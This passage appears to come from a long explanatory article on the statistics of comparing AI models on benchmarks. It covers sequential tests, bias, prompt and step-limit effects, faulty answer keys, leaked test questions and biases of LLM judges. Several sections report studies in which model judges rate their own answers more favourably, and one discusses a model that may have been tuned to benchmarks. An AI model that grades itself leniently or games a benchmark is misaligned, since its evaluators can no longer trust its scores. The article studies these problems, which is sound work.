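These bets favour whichever model is ahead, but if the models are equal the average multiplier is exactly 1. In a fair game, a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and declare a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20, without raising the false-positive rate above 5%.

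On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, where A won 45 of the 70 discordant questions and B won 25, the final stake is

2⁷⁰ × 45! × 25! / 71! = 2.6

which is far below 20, although McNemar's test gave p = 0.017. To end with a stake of at least 20, A would have needed 49 wins out of 70. A single test at the end requires only 44. If A kept winning at the same rate, the stake would reach 20 after about 1,800 questions.

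A confidence sequence comes from making the same kind of bet against every possible value of A's share of discordant wins, not just 50%. The interval contains the values against which the stake is still below 20. After 70 discordant questions, it runs from 46% to 80%, compared with 53% to 75% for an ordinary Wilson interval. It is wider because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time, so the ordinary interval is better for an evaluator who will certainly run all 1,000 questions and test once.

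The questions must be in random order, because a run of easy or related ones at the start could raise the stake. A confidence sequence does not correct for choosing among variants, so a developer who runs this test on 27 variants and stops when any of them passes needs a threshold of 27 × 20 = 540 instead of 20.

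## Errors that more questions do not remove

The methods so far measure luck: in the questions drawn, the answers sampled or the variants tried. But suppose the software that reads model A's answers fails to recognize some correct ones, which lowers A's expected score from 70% to 67%. This is a systematic error, or bias, because it pushes the score in the same direction every time. The two kinds of error combine as

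mean squared error = variance + bias²

Adding questions reduces only the variance. In the table, total error is the square root of the mean squared error:

| Questions | Standard error | Total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 5.6 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.3 points | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | close to 0 |

With 10,000 questions, a typical interval runs from 66.1% to 67.9%. It is narrow and almost never contains A's true accuracy.

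Bias distorts a comparison only if it differs between the models. If the software lowers both models' scores by 3 points, A keeps its 2-point lead. If it lowers only A's score, B appears to lead by 1 point, and with enough questions that false lead becomes statistically significant.

### Prompts and answer extraction

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave three models 200 MMLU questions with several wordings of the prompt. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% with four of the wordings. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and as a result many responses reached the length limit before they were finished. Messing excluded this wording. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished responses wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the average score instead of 2.7%.

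Prompt effects can be larger even without such a failure. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some kinds of task and lowering it on others.

### Unequal budgets and tools

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give outdated or contradictory reports. GPT-6 Astra came first with 28.7%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 25.2%. But Astra could take up to 40 steps per task and the other models only 20, and Astra's median run took 27. With a 40-step limit, Opus scored 27.0%, which cuts Astra's lead from 3.5 percentage points to 1.7.

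The step limit matters even when it is the same for both models:

| Step limit | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 27.2% | 29.2% |
| 60 | – | 30.7% |

At 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash leads by 7.5 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. At 40 steps, 3.8 Flash leads by 2 points, which is not significant, and also scores slightly above Astra. A 20-step limit can still be useful, since a buyer who pays for every step may want to know which model does more with fewer. But adding more tasks at 20 steps would not have shown what happens at 40, so developers of agent benchmarks should publish scores at several limits.

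Tools can have an even larger effect. On MatSciBench, a test of materials science, o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. An agent's scaffold also suits some models better than others. Messing reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and estimated that the resulting shifts in a model's score have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the shifts are independent, the measured gap between two models under a single scaffold has an error of about 4.9 points (also one standard deviation), however many tasks they attempt.

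### Wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for wrong answer keys in about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks (*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). They fitted two response curves to each question. In one, agreement with the key approaches 100% as models get more able, and in the other it approaches zero. The key is suspect if the second curve fits better.

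This analysis flagged 874 questions as suspicious. Excluding questions with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong answer key. Of all 874, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. By these figures, 6 to 7% of the questions analysed are flawed. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark developers had copied without checking.

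The 95% depends on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which decided which keys were wrong after weighing the opinions of several other strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will flag a correct key and then judge it to be wrong.

Wrong keys do surprisingly little harm to a comparison if both models are equally likely to match them. On a true-or-false benchmark where a share e of the keys is wrong, a model with true accuracy s scores

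s − e(2s − 1)

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, models with true accuracies of 96% and 94% score 91.4% and 89.6%. Both scores are more than 4 points too low, but the lead shrinks only from 2 points to 1.8.

Near the top of a benchmark, though, even a few errors in the answer key can outnumber the questions that separate the leading models. For *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers review a benchmark that asks which sense of a word a sentence uses. The review changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions. On the corrected version, the best models score around 95%, and paired tests cannot separate the top three model families. The lexicographers reviewed only questions that a panel of models had flagged as suspicious, so the answer key probably still contains wrong answers that the models agree with.

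### Leaked questions

A model that has seen the test during training can match wrong answer keys more often than its rivals. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the keys identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. On a benchmark with 5% wrong keys, that difference would raise its score by 2 points relative to those models. Greater ability is unlikely to explain agreement with wrong answers. The model's training data included 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel say that its developers may instead have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, and the model's answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

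Leaked questions with correct answer keys are harder to detect, because recalling the answer looks the same as working it out. If a model with 70% accuracy has memorized a random tenth of the questions, its score rises by 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. New or unpublished questions prevent this, but then outsiders can't check the benchmark.

### Judges that favour a position, a length or themselves

When a language model compares two answers, its verdict may depend on which one it reads first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25% of the pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five newer models, all from 2026, hardly ever changed their verdict when the order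 was reversed.

Evaluators can correct for the effect of answer order with little effort by judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results. If model A wins 60% of the time when its answer comes first and 48% when it comes second, its win rate is 54%. A verdict that flips with the order is weak evidence of which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60 to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47 to 51% of the others.

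Length bias can favor longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without adding content, and three judges preferred the padded versions while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the worse answer in one test, to catch judges that reward length, and the better answer in another, to catch judges that penalize it. An evaluator who assumes that judges reward length could correct in the wrong direction.

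Judges also favour their own answers, but measuring this takes care, because a strong model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early studies for mixing up the two. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer:

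self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight models showed the effect. Their rankings contradict one another, so they can't all be right, though one judge might see real strengths that the others miss.

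*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges graded against a written list of criteria, and on two benchmarks it grew with the length of the answer. Self-preference is not universal, however. When Lai and colleagues regraded *CLASHarness* with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Opus in first place among the models limited to 20 steps.

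A judge that is nearly always right can still bias a comparison if its errors depend on which model wrote the answer. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using AI-generated labels in economics, shows more generally that small errors bias an estimate if they correlate with the quantity under study.

Despite these biases, judges usually get the broad order right. Remeli and Hardt, in *Correct Looks Better*, had judges compare answers to questions with known solutions and ranked the models by Bradley–Terry strength. On four of five benchmarks, only 6 to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Rankings this accurate can tell strong models from weak ones, but a leaderboard of 20 models would still have 11 to 17 pairs in the wrong order.

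### A contestant as judge on K-Bench

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, gave nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI agent. Three AI judges scored the results from 0 to 10 without seeing the models' names. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants. These are the average scores of the top two models:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Sol's lead |
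|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 | −0.14 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.61 | 0.42 |

Sol, one of the three judges, scored Opus 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did on average, but scored itself only 0.2 points lower. Without Sol's scores, Opus would lead by about 0.1 points. Yet the published 95% interval for Sol's lead, 0.20 to 0.64, excludes zero. Brueckner and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the tasks while keeping the same three judges, so ten times as many tasks would narrow it without accounting for the choice of judges.

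They estimate Sol's self-preference by comparing how far it placed itself above the other models with how far the other judges did:

(7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = 0.83

The same calculation gives 0.11 for Grok. Sol also gave low scores to models other than Opus. It scored Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 more than 1.5 points lower than the other judges did, but GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, only 0.4 lower. That looks like leniency towards OpenAI models, but no human graded any of the work, so Sol's low scores for Opus may reflect real faults. Brueckner and colleagues rightly call the top of the table unresolved.

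### Treating the setup as a random factor

An evaluator who varies the prompt or the judge can include that variation in the interval. Messing does this with a mixed model in which prompts, like questions, are a sample from a wider set. In simplified form, with N questions and V prompts,

variance of the score = question variance / N + prompt variance / V + interaction variance / (N × V)

More questions don't shrink the middle term. With 1,000 questions, question noise alone gives A's score a standard error of 1.45 points. If scores also vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, using a single prompt raises the standard error to 2.1, ignoring the interaction. Using five prompts lowers it to 1.6, about the same as using 10,000 questions with one prompt. When two models are compared, only the part of the prompt effect that differs between them adds error.

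The same approach works for judges. Sol's leads of 1.50, −0.09 and −0.14 on K-Bench average 0.42, with a standard error of 0.54. With only three judges, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 2.7. This interval is crude, since a contestant is hardly a random draw from all possible judges, but it reflects the disagreement between judges that the published interval leaves out.

Messing applied the method to 4,676 Arena matches, which three judges each scored with five prompts. Intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In his safety and political-ideology data, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. Most of the variance in the safety data came from the judges, and using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each roughly halved the standard error at nine times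 the cost.

Averaging over judges removes only the errors on which they differ. If all of them favour long answers, so does their average.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Removing an error that all the judges share requires some outside standard, usually human verdicts. Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many questions with human verdicts on a small random sample of them:

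corrected score = judge's average on all N questions + average of (human − judge) on the n labelled questions

When n is much smaller than N, the standard error is approximately

√( Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n )

Suppose a judge prefers A to B on 58% of 10,000 prompts. People then compare the answers to 500 of these prompts and prefer A on 53%, while the judge preferred A on 57% of the same 500. The judge overstates A's win rate by 4 points, so the corrected win rate across all 10,000 prompts is 54%.

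The judge improves precision more when it disagrees with people less often. If they disagree on 5% of the prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the 500 human verdicts alone. Achieving the same reduction without the judge would take about 1,500 extra human labels. If they disagree on 20%, the standard error is 2.0, so the judge adds little.

When a judge disagrees with people more than about 25% of the time, the correction gives a less precise estimate than the human votes alone. Messing's full panel of judges and prompts exceeded that threshold, disagreeing with the human vote on 27.5% of Arena matches with a winner. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with people. At 27.5% disagreement, it would make 500 human votes about as informative as 625.

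The labelled questions must be a random sample, and people must grade answers from the same models that the evaluator is comparing. A correction estimated on Claude's answers would not remove GPT-5.6 Sol's leniency towards its own answers.

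## How often published leads survive testing

About 29% of the papers that six leading AI conferences accepted in 2025 have "state of the art" or a variant of it in the abstract. Oh (2026) searched the abstracts for *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, and the counts total 5,974 papers, about twice as many as in 2021. The share ranged from 20% at ACL, a language processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. These figures are a rough measure of how many papers claim the best result, because some abstracts only mention other people's state-of-the-art models, and some papers make the claim in other words.

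In a survey cited by Arawjo, only 16% of benchmark papers reported any statistical analysis. Tests also often don't show which model is better. Oh cites work by Dror and colleagues in which standard methods were inconclusive in half of the comparisons between deep-learning models for language.

### Six audits side by side

Yang and Chen, Kotawala and Chandrahas reanalysed existing leaderboards. Three other studies tested the rankings on their own benchmarks. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Lai and colleagues compared ten models on *CLASHarness*, each limited to 20 steps. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises.

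In the table, a lead "held" if it passed the test in that row.

| Audit | Models and questions | Test | Correction | Neighbours that held | All pairs that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Chen, Open LLM Leaderboard | 395 models, 28,659 questions | Paired, one-sided | None | 3 of 394 | – |
| Kotawala, MMLU-Pro | 10 models, 12,032 questions | Paired, 2.8 standard errors | None | 5 of 9 | – |
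| The same, with subjects as clusters | 10 models, 14 subjects | Paired, 2.8 standard errors | None | 3 of 9 | – |
| Kotawala, four older benchmarks | 5 models | Paired, 2.8 standard errors | None | – | 29 of 40 |
| Chandrahas, MMLU | 9 models, 14,042 questions | Unpaired permutation | Holm | 5 of 8 | 33 of 36 |
| Benchek and colleagues | 9 models, 160 tasks | Paired t-test | Benjamini–Hochberg | 6 of 8 | 34 of 36 |
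| Lai and colleagues | 10 models, 600 tasks | Exact McNemar | Bonferroni | 2 of 9 | 21 of 45 |
| Epstein | 28 models, about 137 questions | Exact McNemar | Holm | 0 of 27 | 154 of 378 |

(Lai and Epstein give totals only for all pairs, but their published scores and tests imply the neighbour counts.)

Kotawala requires a lead of at least 2.8 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96. At 1.96, six of the nine leads between MMLU-Pro neighbours would hold instead of five, and leads in 30 to 33 of the 40 pairs would hold instead of 29.

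### Neighbours and crowded rankings

The share of leads that held ranges from less than 1% to 94%, and much of that variation comes from which pairs of models the auditors tested. On *APEX-Accounting*, only two leads failed, both between models in adjacent ranks. Among Chandrahas's nine models, every lead of two or more places held. On *AusClinBench*, no model has a significant lead over the one ranked just below it, but 154 pairs further apart in the ranking differ significantly.

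How many neighbours hold depends in turn on how crowded the ranking is. The average gap between neighbours is the distance from the top score to the bottom one, divided by the number of models minus one. It can be compared with the standard error of a gap:

| Benchmark | Average gap between neighbours | Typical standard error of a gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, nine models | 2.6 points | 0.5 points | 5 |
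| *APEX-Accounting* | 4.0 points | 1.9 points | 2.1 |
| *CLASHarness* | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 |
| *AusClinBench* | 1.5 points | about 4 points | 0.4 |

These averages don't show how unevenly the models' scores are spaced. On *CLASHarness*, the top seven of the ten models lie within 5.4 points of one another, and the lead survives testing in only two of the 21 pairs among them. It survives in all three pairs among the bottom three models.

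The Open LLM Leaderboard is the extreme case. Even 28,659 questions are too few to rank its 395 models reliably. Yang and Chen found a median gap between neighbouring models of 0.17 standard errors, so a model typically had to rank about ten places above another before its lead passed the one-sided threshold of 1.64 standard errors. If the leaderboard listed only every tenth model, probably at least half of the leads between neighbours would be significant. The figure of 391 unsupported claims out of 394 therefore reflects how crowded the list is, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a developer's claim to beat a handful of rivals.

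The size of the gap is a better guide for such claims. In Kotawala's 40 pairwise comparisons of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all seven gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, as were four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. Bonferroni's correction raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14, and only one of the three additional pairs has a gap of more than 5 points.

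### What the scoring contributes

*APEX-Accounting* separates most models from their neighbours in the ranking with only 160 tasks, partly because it gives partial credit. Each task has about 14 pass-or-fail criteria, and a model's score on the task is the share it meets, averaged over three attempts. The leader, Claude Fable 5, scores 56.4% with a standard error of 1.9 points. On *AusClinBench*, which marks a single answer to each question as right or wrong, a score of 84% has a standard error of 3.1 points.

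Partial credit also affects which model leads. With partial credit, Fable's lead of 3.8 points over Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is significant after correction. But when Benchek and colleagues counted only fully correct work over eight attempts, Fable solved 16 tasks that Muse never solved, and Muse solved 18 that Fable never solved. An employer who can use half-finished accounts may reasonably prefer Fable, but these results give no evidence for choosing either model if the accounts must be finished.

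Fable's lead over Muse is also one of three neighbouring leads that only just passed. The test treats the 160 tasks as independent, but each group of 16 concerns one company and draws on the same files. If the paired differences within a company had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be 1.75 times as large, and all three leads would probably fail. If they did, the leads in at most 31 of the 36 pairs would hold.

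Adding more tasks would not fix another problem, which is how the companies were selected. Benchek and colleagues kept the companies on which three models had scored lowest, and two of those models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also in the ranking. This may have lowered those two models' scores relative to the others. The team doubts that it changed the order, since the successors of two of the filtering models rank first and third. Their high ranks suggest that the selection did not put whole model families at a disadvantage, but they don't show whether it changed the ranks of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

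### What the test contributes

The three leads that failed in Chandrahas's reanalysis of MMLU would probably pass a paired test. They are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, or 2.2 to 2.4 standard errors, so each would pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 threshold. They failed only after Holm's correction over 36 pairs, in an unpaired test, which was all Chandrahas could run on the published totals. If the models' marks had a correlation of even about 0.1, well below the usual range for frontier models, a paired test would confirm all three leads.

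Chandrahas therefore calls three failures an upper bound. The totals are less certain than the test assumes, because their source table does not show whether one team ran all nine models or copied some scores from the models' developers.

For Kotawala's 40 pairs, the number of questions needed was a median of 2.15 times as large when calculated without pairing as with it.

The correction matters most on *AusClinBench*, where 378 pairs lower the threshold for a single pair to about 0.0002. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 82.2%, a lead of about 14 questions. That lead would be significant only if Astra Pro correctly answered every question that Fable did. With just one exception, Astra Pro would have 15 wins and one loss, giving a p-value of 0.0005, which is above the threshold. This is consistent with Epstein's finding of no reliable order among the five highest scorers,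 which include both models.

Epstein also compared the models' separate confidence intervals and found 155 pairs that did not overlap, close to the 154 from the corrected tests. The agreement is partly luck, because the overlap rule is too strict in ignoring pairing and too lenient in ignoring the number of comparisons. By a rough calculation, these two errors cancel when the correlation between two models' marks is about 0.45.

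On *CLASHarness*, the choice of correction for multiple comparisons changes one result. Lai and colleagues used Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0011, and Claude Opus 5's lead of 5.2 points over GPT-5.6 Terra just missed it, with a p-value of 0.0015. Holm's procedure raises the threshold to 0.0021 once 21 pairs have passed, so this lead becomes significant, and at least 22 of the 45 differences are significant. Lai and colleagues conclude that no two models from different companies differ significantly within the leading group, but Terra belongs to that group only because they used the stricter procedure.

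Clustering, by contrast, may make the count of 21 or 22 too high. The 600 tasks come from 20 scenarios, and each run of ten tasks shares one set of files, but McNemar's test treats all 600 as independent.

Kotawala measured how the definition of a cluster affects the number of unresolved comparisons on MMLU-Pro. With the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, six of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, and the number stayed at five or six in 99.9% of resamples. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved. Random clusters left four, the same as no clustering, which is what a sound method should produce. Grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved, but that result deserves little weight because benchmark writers don't sample whole levels of difficulty.

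### Three checks of a broad lead

Oh examined whether a leading model is better across most of a benchmark, which is a different matter from whether its average lead could be luck. The analysis takes up to 20 top models from each of ten leaderboards, 1,702 pairs in all. Each leaderboard averages over separate parts, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU or eight collections of recorded speech. For simplicity, Oh calls all of these datasets. The model with the better average has to pass three checks:

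1. Size: its average gap, divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across datasets, is more than 0.2. This ratio is called Cohen's d.
2. Consistency: it wins on more than 60% of the datasets.
3. Stability: reversing its lead takes the removal of more than 20% of the datasets, starting with its best ones.

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one dataset, by 2 on another and by 1 on each of five more, and loses by 3 on each of the remaining three. A leads by 1 point on average, with d = 0.23, and wins on seven of the ten datasets, so it passes the first two checks. It fails the third because it would trail B on average without the dataset it won by 12 points.

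By these standards, 52% of the pairs failed at least one check. The failure rate was 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, the two language-model leaderboards, and reached 75% on a forecasting benchmark. The overall figure depends on how Oh counted the leaderboards. The ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, because the tabular-data benchmark TabArena appears three times and the forecasting benchmark TSFM-Bench appears twice. Those five entries have the highest failure rates, and on the other five, 45% of the pairs failed.

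#### Whether the thresholds are fair

Oh describes the thresholds as lenient. If the gaps across datasets follow a normal distribution, all three checks measure d, and they can be put on one scale. The expected share of wins is Φ(d), so winning 60% of the datasets takes a d of 0.25. For the stability check, the average of what remains after removing the top 20% has to stay above zero, which requires

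d > φ(0.84) / 0.8 = 0.28 / 0.8 = 0.35

where φ is the height of the normal curve and 0.84 is the value with 80% of the distribution below it. The stability check is therefore much stricter than the check on size, and it corresponds to winning about 64% of the datasets. It was the check that pairs failed most often on eight of the ten leaderboards.

A d of 0.35 is not an outrageous demand, but it has no fixed relation to chance. The lead in standard errors is d multiplied by the square root of the number of datasets. A lead with a d of 0.35 is only 1.0 standard error with eight datasets, and 3.0 with 72. Oh also ran an uncorrected Wilcoxon test on every pair, and the two sets of results diverge in the way this predicts:

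| Leaderboard | Datasets | Pairs significant on the Wilcoxon test | Pairs that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena, sorting into several classes | 8 | 7% | 41% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 9% | 54% |
| LiveBench | 21 | 49% | 56% |
| MMLU | 57 | 75% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 65% | 25% |

With eight datasets, many leads passed the checks that could easily be luck. With 57 or more, many failed that luck would rarely produce. (Some of the significant results on TSFM-Bench may favour the model with the worse average, because in 45% of its pairs that model won or tied at least half of the datasets.)

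The result also depends on how finely a benchmark divides its questions. If the 1,000 questions on which A leads B by 2 points, or 2.4 standard errors, are independent, dividing them into ten groups of 100 gives a d of about 0.76, which easily passes the stability check. Dividing the same answers into 100 groups of ten gives 0.24, which fails, because the gap between A and B is noisier in smaller groups.

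For the same reason, Oh's finding that more datasets do not help is weaker than it sounds. On MMLU, 30% of the pairs failed with seven subjects and 39% with all 57. More subjects make an average lead more certain, but the share of wins, the share of removable datasets and d all settle at fixed values instead of growing. With few subjects, chance tends to exaggerate d, so fewer pairs fail. The paper's table for a win rate of 50% shows failure rates from 35% to 75%, although Oh writes that they stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient thresholds.

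The checks are still useful for testing claims of breadth. A high average does not establish that a model is better "across tasks". Developers can publish the number of datasets won, as Oh proposes, without running new experiments. The claim is weakest at the top of a leaderboard. Among the ten best models on MMLU, 53% of the pairs failed, compared with 20% among the best 60, and the first two models were 0.07 points apart.

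### Unresolved leads are often real

These counts don't measure how many published leads are false. Suppose that, before the test, all differences between two models were equally likely, in either direction. A lead of 0.17 standard errors, the median on the Open LLM Leaderboard, then gives the leader a 57% chance of being truly better. At 1 standard error, which is far from significant, the chance is 84%. More than half of the 391 unsupported claims are therefore probably correct, although the data are not enough to identify which ones.

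A lead that is not significant as one of 378 comparisons can also be significant when tested alone. On *AusClinBench*, GPT-6 Astra Pro made about 10 errors and Claude Fable 5 about 24. Even if they never failed on the same question, Astra Pro alone would have been right on 24 questions and Fable 5 alone on 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Any overlap in their errors would make the evidence stronger. A clinic that had planned to compare only these two models could conclude that Astra Pro answers questions about the rules more accurately.

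Epstein planned one comparison of this kind in advance, which was whether the leading model's accuracy was measurably above or below 90%. Astra Pro's interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes 90%, so the plan called for writing more questions. Epstein raised the threshold to 95% after seeing earlier results. That would normally be suspicious, but the interval also includes 95%, so the conclusion is the same.

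### A 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index

Some current leads are too large for these disputes to matter. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index, which measures the share of 240 real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's.

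If the models had worked on separate projects, the standard error of the difference would be

√( 0.413 × 0.587 / 240 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 240 ) = 4.1 points

and the lead of 20.3 points would be 4.9 standard errors. The models worked on the same projects, so the correct figure depends on how far their successes overlap. In the worst case for Fable, it never succeeded on a project that its rival also completed. The two models would then differ on 62.3% of the projects, and the standard error would be

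√( (0.623 − 0.203²) / 240 ) = 4.9 points

The lead would still be 4.1 standard errors, with a confidence interval from about 11 to 30 points. It would pass the Bonferroni threshold for comparing all 190 pairs of models on a 20-model leaderboard, and remain significant even if Anthropic had picked the best of 2,000 variants. About 55 projects would have been enough to establish the lead if it were the only comparison.

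This calculation accounts only for chance. Anthropic published all three scores and built two of the three models, and an agent's score can depend heavily on its tools, time limit and effort setting. Differences in these settings would have to explain about 11 of the 20 points before chance could plausibly explain the rest.

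## Safety-relevant comparisons

Developers and governments also compare AI models to decide whether a new one is safe to release. They want to know how much it can do without human help and how often it does something harmful. Both are harder to measure than accuracy on a benchmark. Too few tasks are difficult enough to test the most capable models, and harmful answers can be so rare that a test of ordinary size produces none.

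### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times professionals on each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

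METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = σ( β(ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a response curve from item response theory that uses the logarithm of the time humans take instead of an estimated difficulty. Hours are easier to interpret than CAISI's points, but they measure capability only if the time humans take predicts how hard a task is for an AI model.

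The curve also gives the horizon at other success rates. For 80% it is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the published results for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. It would have an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. On a curve this shallow, an error of 5 percentage points in a success rate near 50% moves the 50% horizon by about 40%.

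The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR divides a task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.5's interval

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the interval, METR resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling at all three levels counts some of the noise more than once, so the interval may be too wide.

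Most of the interval's width comes from a shortage of long tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 would take a person eight hours or more. If a resample leaves out the long tasks that the model failed, little data remains to locate the point where its success rate drops below half, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. This is why the upper end is more than four times the estimate.

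METR later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them long. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to a range of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new suite measured the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, less precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

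### Twelve hours or seven

In March 2026 METR examined how much the estimates depend on its own choices. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model, because it was closest to the limit of the suite:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
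| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

Counting every short task as a success can only improve the model's results, yet it lowers the horizon by three hours. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A failure to which the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. Failures on short tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

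A shared slope reduces this problem. Among the methods METR tried, it also made the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer its lower estimate.

The drop to about seven hours comes from leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public. For most other models, removing these tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%. The drop for Opus 4.6 is due almost entirely to a few research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. The success rate went from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so a few tasks can move a horizon by hours even when no answers have leaked.

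The correction for task lengths is more speculative. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR cannot rule out any effect from zero to a 60% reduction in those horizons.

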